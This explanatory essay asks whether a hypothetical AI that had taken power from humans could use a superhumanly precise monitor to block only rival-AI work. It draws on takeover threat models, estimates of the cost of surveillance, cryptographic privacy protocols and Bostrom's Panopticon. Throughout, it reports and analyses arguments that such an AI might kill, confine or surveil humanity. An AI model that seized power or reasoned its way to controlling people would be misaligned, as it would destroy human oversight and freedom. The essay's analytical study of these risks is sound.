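# Whether a Superhumanly Precise Monitor Would Let a Custodian AI Restrict Only Dangerous Activity

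## The custodian scenario and two ways to restrict people

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize power and humans lose it. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses the phrase for cases where the systems themselves take power, not those where a group of people uses AI to rule everyone else. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, sets a stricter test. The AIs must end up with effectively all power, and they must not have gained it through deals with humans that they then mostly honour.

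Much of the writing on takeover is about extinction, but one can happen without the other. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future while people stay alive and even prosper. An AI in charge of such a world is a custodian AI. It holds effective power over humans and keeps them alive, whether or not it values their freedom.

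Those people could survive with very different degrees of freedom. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures that the physicist Max Tegmark described in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In "Gatekeeper", people create a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to prevent a second superintelligence while interfering as little as it can. Humans there live among helper robots and human-machine cyborgs, but technological progress never resumes, which is a large loss even under such a restrained ruler. The Gatekeeper is restrained because its designers gave it that goal. A custodian that had seized power against its developers' intentions would have no such instruction, so it would need some other reason to hold back.

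All of this is hypothetical, and estimates of the danger vary widely. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), they range from computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust to AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Some people giving these estimates mean extinction and others mean loss of control, so a high figure is not necessarily a forecast that everyone dies. In mid-2026, an expert panel gave a better-defined estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid up to 2030 and 2% if it is slow. This forecast covers deaths and doesn't address who would rule the survivors. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 judged that AI systems at the time could not yet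 cause a loss of control, and according to Computer Weekly it found too little evidence to determine when or how they might.

### Why people might survive, and why they would still be a risk

A powerful AI would need very little of its resources to keep humans alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the whole species needs about 800 gigawatts. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives that figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. It is a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, which receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, which would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

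Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not keep humans alive just because doing so would take few of its resources, as a man with $170 billion does not hand a stranger $77 just because he would never miss it. Trade would not protect humans for long either. In the model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), the gains from trading with humans fall to zero as the AI stops depending on them. In the online companion to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the question *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* by saying that humans would last only if they stayed useful to the AI or if it cared about them, and they expect neither.

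Greenblatt agrees that an AI with all the power and no motive to spare people would end up killing them, probably as a by-product of its industry. But Greenblatt thinks a slight motive is more likely than not, and that it could be enough when sparing people takes so little. Greenblatt therefore guesses that a takeover would bring a 25% chance of extinction and kill about half of all living people in expectation. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful and treats survival without power as a likely outcome, on the premise that AIs would endorse human welfare at least slightly. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) concludes more cautiously that catastrophe is not guaranteed just because an AI ignores human interests and is vastly stronger than humans. Nobody has a way to test these arguments and rough guesses. The custodian scenario assumes that people survive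 and concerns what happens afterward.

What happens next depends on whether the survivors can still harm the custodian. Bales suggests that free humans might try to shut the system down or build a competing one. But Bales also notes that a system must be able to overpower humans to become a custodian, and humans may pose no threat to one that strong. The argument therefore needs a system able to overpower humans but still vulnerable to them. Bales calls this range of capabilities a Goldilocks zone, and it may not exist.

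The zone is more plausible if humans could build a rival AI, meaning a second powerful AI. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have produced one superintelligence could produce another, and that the second might be a problem for the first even if people alone were not. On this view, a custodian far stronger than every human army could still have a reason to care what a few engineers are building.

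That reason could also lead the custodian to kill everyone, since this would remove the risk too. Soares thinks killing people would be much easier than building a monitoring system that catches clever people who are trying to get around it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and others reply that a powerful AI could guard against humans using a trivial amount of resources. The monitor therefore matters for people's survival as well as their freedom, because the custodian has less reason to kill people if it can watch them reliably and with few resources.

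### Banning advanced computing, or stopping one use of it

Suppose the custodian has decided to let people live but wants no rival AI. It could ban advanced computing by forbidding anyone to own or run machines above a certain power. This is a blanket restriction, a rule that bars everyone from a whole class of activity, including harmless cases. Weather forecasters would lose their models and chemists their simulations of new drugs.

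The custodian could instead let people compute as they please and step in only when someone sets out to train a rival AI. This is targeted restriction, which means intervening only against the particular acts or people judged dangerous. The forecasters and the chemists carry on as before. To do this, the custodian needs a monitor, a system that observes people and judges whether their actions are dangerous. The monitor has to distinguish a storm model from the early stages of a superintelligence, even when the people building the superintelligence have labelled it a storm model.

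Bales remarks that preventing a human threat might require banning only a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. These bans would still be blanket restrictions, however, and how much people lost would depend on which technologies were banned. They would lose a great deal if computing were among them.

People have already considered a version of this choice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which governments would stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Those governments would be protecting humanity from AI, the reverse of the custodian's position, but they would be stopping the same activity. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for those between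 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs alone. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of specialised AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so none of these numbers marks the point where danger begins. They set their limits low because a limit set too high could be disastrous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the prohibited amount of computation. The draft would therefore rule out new training runs no larger than ones that have already happened without catastrophe. The rules limit operations and chips because inspectors can count those but not intentions.

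Rules based on a stand-in like this also tend to widen. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. To keep the same assurance, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must watch would have to fall just as fast, from 16 chips to less than one within three years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. The draft's restriction on research into better methods is meant to prevent this, but it adds another activity to those already restricted. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring home computers would be possible and are sure that it would be morally undesirable.

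A superhumanly precise monitor would not need a falling limit because it could go beyond tracking chips and identify what they were being used for. The draft applies similar reasoning on a smaller scale. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips because finer control would permit more safe uses with fewer inspections.

### Measuring a detector

How narrow a restriction can be depends on how well the monitor distinguishes dangerous cases from harmless ones. A smoke alarm can illustrate the terms.

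Suppose people cook 1,000 dinners in a shared kitchen, and ten of the dinners start fires. The base rate, the share of all monitored cases that are dangerous, is 1%. The smoke alarm rings for nine of the ten fires, so its sensitivity, the share of dangerous cases it flags, is 90%. Burnt toast also sets it off during 99 of the 990 harmless dinners, so its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 10%. Although the alarm catches most fires and stays silent for most harmless dinners, 99 of its 108 alarms are false, and that share grows as fires get rarer.

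Now suppose the landlord wires the alarm to the gas supply, so that every alarm ends a dinner. The alarm still misses one fire in ten, so the landlord makes it more sensitive until it catches all ten, but it then also cuts off 300 ordinary dinners. Those 300 are the safety margin, which is the harmless activity restricted in case some of it is dangerous. A perfect alarm would need no margin. A ban on cooking would also catch all ten fires, but its safety margin would be all 990 ordinary dinners.

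A blanket restriction is the widest possible safety margin, and a better detector lets the landlord narrow that margin without accepting more fires. Whether the landlord does so depends on how much fires and spoiled dinners each matter to the landlord, and a landlord who never eats there may give the dinners no weight.

### Observation and interference

The alarm in that kitchen was observing when it only sensed smoke, and interfering once it could shut off the gas. Interference here means an act that blocks, punishes or alters what a person does, and observing alone does not count.

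A retired meteorologist wants to train a large storm model at home. Under the ban on advanced computing, she cannot do it, but an inspector can check that she is complying by counting her chips, without reading her files or letters. Under targeted restriction, she can train her model without interference, but the monitor observes nearly everything she does. It reads her code and messages, and perhaps forms a view of her intentions, because it has no other way to find out that she is harmless.

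Her case raises the questions of whether a monitor could make narrow restriction possible and whether the custodian would then choose it. The answers can differ, since a custodian might have a superb monitor, watch everybody with it, and still keep the ban on computing. Bales thinks much depends on the AI's goals. On this view, a system that pursues some goal without limit might treat even minor human interference as a threat and repress it, but whether AI systems will have such goals is an open empirical question.

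The other question is whether observation harms people the custodian never interferes with. This remains open even if the answer to the first question is yes. If the monitor works and the custodian uses it sparingly, the meteorologist gets her storm model and may have lost nothing. But constant observation may itself be a harm, whatever the observer does with what it learns. Or the harm may come more from the custodian's power over her than from the watching. Bales defines domination as illegitimate power over another person and notes that, on one view in political philosophy, a person can be dominated even if no one ever exercises that power.

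Better detection would not settle which of these positions is right, because a monitor with 100% sensitivity and no false alarms would never stop the meteorologist by mistake but would still have read all her letters.

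## The case for watching widely and intervening narrowly

A police officer needs to know whether a bag contains a bomb. Without equipment, the officer can either open it and see everything inside, including the owner's medicines and letters, or leave it closed and learn nothing. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, used this example in a 2018 talk to explain why people usually treat surveillance as a trade-off between privacy and security. A bomb-sniffing dog largely removes the trade-off, because the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog never made a mistake, the officer would learn only that a harmless bag contains no bomb.

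A more accurate dog also protects privacy better, although people who dislike surveillance often fear that it will become more effective. Suppose 10,000 bags pass through a station and one holds a bomb. If the dog has a false alarm rate of 2%, the officer has to search about 200 harmless bags, and lowering the rate to 0.1% reduces that to about ten. The same reasoning favours a superhumanly precise monitor. If it could distinguish the meteorologist's storm model from a rival AI as reliably as a perfect dog picks out a bomb, the custodian would need to know only that her machines were harmless.

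Garfinkel mentions a second advantage, which is harder to carry over to software. The owner of the bag can see the dog examine it and hear whether the dog barks, so the officer can't easily invent an alarm, but nobody can observe a program deciding whom to flag in this way. Garfinkel thinks other safeguards could partly make up for this, since engineers can read a program's code, log what it does and measure how often it is wrong, all of which is difficult with the judgement of individual officers. A program is also unlikely to misuse its access for personal reasons, such as looking up a former girlfriend. Analysts at the US National Security Agency apparently made such searches often enough to have a nickname for them, LoveInt.

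### Answering one question and no others

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) turns the idea behind the dog into a general framework. Structured transparency means arranging information flows to answer a stated question and reveal nothing else. More formally, a system has it to the extent that it enforces a chosen rule about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it.

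Such rules are hard to enforce on ordinary information for two reasons. The first is the copy problem, which is that once somebody has a copy of a document, its owner has no technical means of controlling what they do with it. The second is the bundling problem, which is that a single fact usually comes attached to others. A doorman checking whether a customer is old enough to enter can read everything on her driving licence, because her date of birth would prove nothing if she cut it out and showed him only that. The traditional remedy is for a trusted outsider to look at everything and report only the answer, but then somebody has to watch the outsider.

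Trask and colleagues divide the task of solving these problems into five parts. Suppose the custodian wants to know only whether the meteorologist's computers are training a rival AI. Input privacy means whoever runs the check can process her files without being able to read them, much as a postal service carries a sealed letter. Output privacy means the custodian can't work out the contents of her files from the answer. A detailed danger score might fail this test if small changes in it revealed what she had altered that day, so a yes or no would be safer.

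The other three parts help establish whether the answer can be trusted and who controls the question. Input verification assures the custodian that the files it checked are the ones running on her machines rather than a decoy. Output verification shows that the answer came from the agreed check and no other. Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement. Without it, the custodian could start by asking about rival AIs and later use the same equipment to find out who had complained about the custodian.

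Verification normally requires giving up some privacy. A tax auditor, for example, has to see a company's books to know that they are accurate. Cryptography can reduce this conflict. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data that stays encrypted, and secure multi-party computation splits the work among several parties so that none of them sees the underlying data. In theory, techniques like these can carry out any computation on hidden inputs, but Trask and colleagues noted that homomorphic encryption needed heavy computation even for simple tasks, that multi-party computation needed a great many messages between the parties, and that the field lacked the general-purpose software for widespread use. The techniques help only by making it unnecessary to hand over a copy of the data, so they can't recall copies that somebody already has.

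### Finding one phone near three robbed banks

In the High Country Bandits case, the FBI was trying to identify someone who had robbed several banks. It obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had each been near at least one of three banks when it was robbed, and found a single phone that had been near all three. Its owner turned out to be one of the robbers. The search also gave the FBI the numbers of nearly 150,000 bystanders, and the public doesn't know whether the bureau kept, investigated or shared them.

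*Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) showed how investigators could find that one phone without collecting the rest. Its method is a form of private set intersection, which finds the entries that several lists share and keeps the others hidden.

In a smaller, invented example, three phone masts near three robbed banks recorded 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 phones. Sixty phones appear on exactly two of the lists and one appears on all three, so there are 9,938 different phones. If the police simply collect the lists, they find their suspect within seconds, but they also learn where 9,937 other people were at a particular time, including some who were visiting a clinic or a lover.

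With private set intersection, three separate agencies have to cooperate. Suppose they are the police, a court and a privacy regulator.

1. A repository holds the lists in encrypted form, with every phone number under three locks, one for each agency. This first kind of encryption, called ElGamal, adds randomness, so the same number looks different each time it appears and nobody can match the lists yet.
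2. Each agency in turn removes its own ElGamal lock and adds a temporary lock of another kind, called Pohlig-Hellman. The other two agencies' locks stay on throughout, so no agency can read a number.
3. Pohlig-Hellman encryption adds no randomness, so the same phone number now produces the same scrambled string on every list. The agencies compare the lists and find one string that appears on all three.
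4. The agencies check how many matches they have before unlocking anything. If there were 400 instead of one, any agency could delete its temporary key, and nobody would see a name until they had agreed on a narrower search. With a single match, all three unlock that string and read the number.

The swap in the second step is possible because the order of the locks doesn't matter. A Pohlig-Hellman lock raises a number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. If the prime is only 23 and the phone number is 2, an agency whose secret power is 3 turns 2 into 8, and a second agency whose secret power is 5 turns 8 into 16. If the second agency goes first, it turns 2 into 9, and the first agency then turns 9 into 16, the same result. Real systems use enormous primes, which make it impractical to work out the secret powers from the results.

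At the end the police have one phone number. They also know how long each list was and that sixty unidentified phones appeared twice, but none of this extra information identifies anyone.

*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) tested a faster version on 150,000 entries, the size of the real case. The 2014 version took 116 minutes. The new version took 10.5 minutes on three servers, a negligible delay in an investigation that lasts days.

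They applied the same approach to contact chaining, in which investigators start from a suspect and look at everyone the suspect called, then everyone those people called, and so on. If each person has 30 contacts, three steps reach about 27,000 people. The chain can also pass through a popular pizza restaurant and pick up all its recent customers. In the 2016 design, those 27,000 identities stay encrypted, and investigators can decrypt only the few that also appear on other lists, such as phones near a crime scene.

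American police have also narrowed such searches without cryptography. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, they obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres. Google gave them more detail about progressively fewer people until they had three names, including Okello Chatrie's. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that obtaining such location data is a search under the Fourth Amendment, and it left a lower court to decide whether this one was reasonable (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in a separate opinion that no judge had supervised the narrowing and that Google and the police had too much discretion. A cryptographic protocol would have limited that discretion by making the other records unreadable. Google has since stopped keeping location histories on its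 servers, so police with the same warrant would now find nothing there.

Private set intersection suits questions that investigators can define exactly in advance. A program can check whether a phone appears on three lists by matching strings, without having to understand anything about the owner. There is no list of people who intend to build a rival AI, so to find them a monitor would have to interpret what people write, buy and build.

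### An AI inside a sealed boundary

Eric Drexler, who proposed the name "structured transparency", considers this harder kind of search in *Security without Dystopia*, where he describes controls that designers could combine. A query budget limits how many questions investigators may ask, and a filter blocks questions of the wrong kind. A time window might open recent data to investigators and seal older records. Redaction removes names and other identifying details. An AI can search rich data in a secure environment and release its findings only in a filtered report. Sensitive steps can require several parties to use their keys together, and overseers can withdraw permissions if someone abuses them.

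A simple query budget can rule out mass surveillance. If 1,000 investigators can each look up only 20 people a month, then no matter how many people they want to examine, they can examine at most 20,000 a month, or one in 400,000 of a population of eight billion.

Drexler sketches a system that combines these controls to detect plots such as hijackings or bioterrorism. AI systems inside a sealed boundary have access to rich sources of information and can follow any clue, but they can send out only specific identifiers of threats. Human investigators outside the boundary may then ask a limited number and range of questions about that case. If there is substantial evidence of a serious threat, they can get more information, much as they would with a subpoena. The relevant findings go to the people who decide whether to act.

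In the custodian's world, the AI inside the boundary might connect a shipment of chips, an unusual electricity bill and a joke in a private message, and conclude that one group was training a rival AI. It would report the group without mentioning the joke. It would also read the meteorologist's code and letters, find nothing dangerous and report nothing. No one outside the boundary could tell whether the AI had examined her.

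The sketch depends on an accurate detector. Whoever receives a bare alarm can't see the clues behind it and must either trust the AI or ask to see more. Each false alarm could therefore expose an innocent person's private life, and an unreliable detector would repeatedly expose the information that the boundary was supposed to protect. A superhumanly precise monitor would improve the arrangement a great deal, because people would seldom need to check its alarms.

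Drexler admits that large systems of this kind would be complex, that there would be more ways to break or attack them as they grew, and that people would need good reasons to trust how others had designed and run them. His design is only an outline and has had no test comparable to the bank search's. Trask and colleagues give a more basic warning that precise control over information doesn't make the purpose a good one. Someone could analyse people's online activity with perfect encryption and still use the results to manipulate them. The boundary would protect whatever question its designers chose, and a custodian could choose a broad one.

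### Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon

The second version of the case starts from the danger and works back to the amount of watching needed to prevent it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the hypothesis that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing illegal acts, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question.

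Bostrom describes an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might close university physics departments, confiscate glass and batteries, and enforce the bans with informants and police raids. In his optimistic version, people abandon their cities and live without electricity or glass. These blanket restrictions have an enormous safety margin, because almost everyone they affect is harmless.

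Milder measures wouldn't be enough. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die, and secrecy fails once someone rediscovers the method. Persuasion works poorly because a single remaining attacker may be able to do the damage. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want to attack might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows beforehand who will prepare an attack, so the remaining option is to watch everyone closely enough to intercept anyone who starts. People could then keep their glass and batteries. Bostrom concludes that this surveillance, together with effective global governance, would stabilise most such vulnerabilities and make it safe for science and technology to continue.

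Bostrom imagines a system called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (the name is deliberately Orwellian) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. An arrest or another penalty may follow in the small fraction of cases where the wearer ignores repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

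This sequence makes false alarms less harmful, because they usually end in a conversation. If the software wrongly flagged each of eight billion people just once a year, though, officers would have to review about 22 million recordings a day. At five minutes each, that would take roughly 230,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. A superhuman classifier could eliminate almost all of these false alarms, so far fewer people would have a stranger watching them through their own tag.

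Bostrom includes some privacy protections. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Other people and AI systems monitor the officers for abuse. In one variation, the system sends an anonymised recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens and forwards it to the authorities only if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look.

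Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would take less than 1% of global economic output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 figure illustrates what falling prices might allow, and he doesn't claim that anyone could have built the system for that sum in 2019. He also suggests that the system could save money overall, because it might nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

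The argument supports only a narrow use of this equipment. Bostrom wants states to be able to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and elsewhere in the paper he puts that majority at more than 99% of the population. Such acts include destroying a city but not holding an unpopular opinion. The threat of devastation gives no direct reason to police anything else, even though the tags would record it all.

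Bostrom's Panopticon shows how a custodian AI could watch everyone and stop only a few of them, but his moral argument for doing so doesn't apply to a custodian. Nearly everyone would want somebody to stop a person who was about to destroy a city, but many people living under a custodian might welcome engineers' efforts to build a rival AI that could set them free. Because the custodian would be protecting its own position, even a very short list of forbidden acts could lack the public support that Bostrom relies on.

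Bostrom concedes serious drawbacks even where the justification does apply. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion. A dominant ideology or an intolerant majority could impose itself on every part of life, and people with unusual lifestyles or beliefs would no longer find refuge in anonymity. Others might become bland and guarded if they thought everything they said was on the record. Even a system that was built but left switched off would carry a risk of what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because somebody might later switch it on. As a partial safeguard, Bostrom proposes structured transparency, with several independent parties having to consent before the system operates, but leaves open how likely this is to succeed. The paper claims only that the danger is a reason in favour of such surveillance, and that discussions of surveillance had largely overlooked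 it. It doesn't judge whether the arguments in favour outweigh those against.

### Whether the narrow aim would last

Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, sums up the obvious objection by imagining an announcement that the world is safe but everybody now lives under Big Brother. People have good reason to recoil from that, given the history of secret police such as East Germany's Stasi and the Soviet Union's KGB. But Bostrom has already granted the point about oppression, and a defender can answer that living this way is still better than the destruction of civilisation.

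*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a harder objection. A government can't prevent catastrophes unless it stays in power, so staying in power becomes part of its job. Even a government that wanted to stop only mass murder would have a reason to find and crush dissidents. It would also have a reason to block harmless inventions that might enrich a new class of rivals, as trade and industry enriched the merchants who challenged the landowners of feudal Europe. The list of forbidden acts would grow even if nobody changed their mind about which acts could destroy a city.

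The essay's figure that at least 15% of people would strongly resent and resist such a state is a guess. The mechanism doesn't depend on that figure, and better detection wouldn't remove the mechanism, because a more accurate monitor would find dissidents as efficiently as bombers. According to the essay, a filter that stopped only harmful technologies would be ideal, partly because clumsy bans can also hold back inventions that would protect people from the dangerous ones. In the essay's view, though, probably nobody could build such a filter and keep it that narrow.

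Nielsen argues that we have hardly begun to explore how human institutions could design better surveillance systems, because past ones mostly served the regimes that ran them, had little outside oversight, and seldom divided the work among parties with different motives. Nielsen proposes a search for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks and guarantee liberties at least as good as today's, using mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere. Nielsen also observes that Apple knows far more about its users than the Stasi knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done individuals relatively little harm, and takes this as a sign that knowledge need not lead to abuse. This is only an impression, and the comparison is weak evidence about a government that has both the information and the police, since Apple, as Nielsen acknowledges,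 doesn't have the power of life and death over its customers.

A custodian AI may have less reason than a government to widen the list of activities it restricts. Dissent endangers governments because they depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers who might stop obeying. An AI that ran its own factories and defences would depend on none of them, and could ignore a protest that would bring down a president. If a rival AI is the only threat to its power, it needs to stop only that danger, and most of the pressure to widen the list disappears. Some would remain, because work in computer science or chip design could help create a rival. The objection that the list will grow is therefore weaker against an extremely secure custodian than against a human state, but it becomes stronger again if the custodian is less secure than it appears.

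The astronomer Milan Ćirković raises a different problem in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, that surveillance might create some of the people it is meant to find. He suggests that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of the people willing to destroy civilisation. His example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who invites aliens to invade after a revolutionary regime has ruined her life. A novel can show that this is conceivable but not how often it happens. If Ćirković is right, wide monitoring would raise the base rate of dangerous cases. A monitor that caught every plot could cope with the increase, but one that missed a fixed share of plots would miss a larger number.

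### Limiting what the custodian knows, or only what it does

Structured transparency and the Panopticon would both let the meteorologist run her storm model, but they differ in how much they reveal about her. Under structured transparency, the custodian learns only that she is harmless, so it would have no other information about her to use if it later became hostile or curious. In the Panopticon, cameras record her whole day, and she relies on the authorities to act only on certain things they see. A change of policy could let them use years of recordings against her. Real systems could fall between the two, as Bostrom's redactions and shared permissions do, but each of these measures protects her only to the extent that it keeps information from somebody.

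The Panopticon's standard is the easier one for a superhuman monitor to meet. It requires the monitor to recognise dangerous intentions accurately and the custodian to leave everyone else alone. How much either of them knows doesn't affect whether they meet it.

The standard of structured transparency is harder to meet because a monitor can't judge a person's intentions without learning much else about her. A bomb-sniffing dog also smells the medicines in a bag, but it can't tell the officer about them. A monitor that could judge whether the meteorologist meant to build a rival AI would have to understand her letters, her grudges and her sense of humour, and it could describe all of them. Her privacy would depend on a boundary like the one in Drexler's sketch. The monitor would have to be a separate system that could send out only its verdict, kept no record of anything else it learned, and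 stayed closed even if the custodian tried to open it.

That last condition is the hardest to meet. In the bank example, a court or a regulator could refuse to use its key, and the police couldn't override the refusal. People living under a custodian would have no such independent body unless the custodian created one and gave up the ability to overrule it. If the custodian did its own monitoring, nothing would separate the monitor from the AI that held power over the meteorologist. That AI would have read her letters, so it could promise only to act narrowly on what it knew.

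## The case that a powerful AI could afford to police each person

Drexler's sealed boundary and Bostrom's freedom tags both assume that somebody will go to the trouble of watching billions of people. In 2023, Nate Soares and several readers argued about whether a powerful AI would find this worthwhile, in the comments under Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*

Soares gives two reasons why an AI that is completely indifferent to people would kill them. First, it can take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, and it gains from burning the biosphere whenever that yields more energy than the burning uses up. Second, if it left people alone, it would have to build all its infrastructure to withstand whatever rival superintelligence they made next.

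In a footnote, Soares adds that killing people sounds much easier than monitoring them while they try to subvert the monitor, and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?"

The footnote compares killing people with watching them but doesn't estimate how hard either would be. Killing could be easier even if a powerful AI could do both with almost no effort, and the replies focused on this missing estimate.

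### Christiano's trillionth

Paul Christiano complained that Soares should have used numbers. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humanity. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources was about $100 a year.

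If those guesses are roughly right, a very powerful AI would have little reason to kill anyone for resources or out of fear, and even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than either motive. Christiano therefore put the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at about 50%, not 99%.

Christiano didn't describe how the AI would use its trillionth of resources. Another commenter suggested several superintelligent AI police for each person, which would take few resources compared with the energy that keeps the person alive. The same police could run the place where people lived and control its technology. The AI wouldn't need to invent anything, since it would be copying the software and robots that already protected everything else it owned.

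This suggestion arose in a disagreement about what people would lose. Soares accepted that it would be wrong to predict humanity's death if one actually expected humanity to be confined to the solar system, "shackled forever to a low tech level", but thought such confinement unlikely. The commenter replied that people might just receive a small share of the resources, and that the AI could avoid imposing either restriction without giving up much.

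This part of the exchange comes closest to the case for targeted restriction. But the commenter claimed only that letting people keep advanced technology would take few resources, not that a custodian would want to let them.

### How much power the guards would use

Nobody knows how much energy a superintelligent guard would need, but the human brain is a useful comparison. It runs on 20 watts, a fraction of a cent's worth of electricity an hour, according to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, an interview about economies run by AI. If AI hardware became as efficient as the brain, five guards, each with a brain's computing power, would together use 100 watts, as much as the body of the person they were guarding.

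A guard for each of eight billion people would take 800 gigawatts in total. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380,000 gigawatts, so an AI that had spread through the solar system could give each guard more than 400 times the power of a brain and stay within Christiano's trillionth. The commenter's claim is easily believable for an AI of that size.

The claim is not believable for an AI that has just seized power and has to use something like today's chips. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so one for each of the world's eight billion people would need 5,600 gigawatts, well above the roughly 3,500 gigawatts that the world's power stations produce on average. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s, their treaty limit, at $500,000. At that price, eight billion would cost $250 trillion, more than two years of world output. An early custodian would have to share each chip among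 many people, and most of them would get very little attention.

### The cost of reading everything people say

Sharing chips would be practical if watching an ordinary person took little computing. Suppose a language model reads a transcript of everything that everyone says, and each person speaks 20,000 tokens a day, or about 15,000 English words. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process. Eight billion people would produce 160 trillion tokens a day, or about 58,000 trillion a year.

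The cost depends on the model, because a small one is far cheaper to run than the most capable one. The prices below are assumptions chosen to show the range, and the last column uses a round figure of $100 trillion a year for world output.

| Assumed price per million tokens | Cost per person per year | Cost for everyone per year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.73 | $5.8 billion | 0.006% |
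| $1 | $7.30 | $58 billion | 0.06% |
| $10 | $73 | $584 billion | 0.6% |

Even the highest figure is about half the cost of Bostrom's Panopticon at $140 per person. A custodian that owned the chips wouldn't pay a market price for them and would give up only their other uses.

This is the cost of reading each transcript once, which might catch a careless remark but would probably miss a plan that people discussed in fragments over several months. Rereading each person's previous year of speech every day would require processing 365 times as many tokens, raising the cost to $2.1 trillion a year at the lowest price and $21 trillion, a fifth of world output, at the middle one. The custodian could save most of this by keeping short notes on each person, but the notes might omit a detail that seemed harmless at first and became important months later.

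Video would also be expensive. If each second took 250 tokens, sixteen waking hours would come to 14.4 million tokens, 720 times as many as a day's speech, and watching everyone would cost about $4.2 trillion a year at the lowest price. The estimate also omits the microphones and cameras, and the robots or police who would have to reach a suspect in time. It leaves out written messages and computer code, where people building a rival AI would do much of their work. Transcripts also don't include the thoughts people keep to themselves.

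The most serious omission is the one Soares mentions in a footnote, that some people would try to defeat the monitor. Nearly everyone else would be easy to watch because they would have nothing to hide, but a few engineers might talk in code or leave their microphones in another room. The average cost per person is a poor guide to the cost of catching them.

The custodian wouldn't have to spend the same amount on everyone. Suppose a cheap first reading picked out one person in 10,000 for closer attention. That would be 800,000 people, and the custodian could spend $100,000 a year on each of them for $80 billion, less than a thousandth of world output. But this works only if the first reading picks out the right people, and a clever opponent would try to avoid being selected. Soares's objection is therefore stronger against the monitor's reliability than against its cost.

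### Weak AIs and competing AIs

Christiano's argument about resources concerned very powerful AIs. A weaker AI might kill many people during the takeover, either because it carried out threats meant to make humans back down or because it had no other reliable way to ensure they were harmless.

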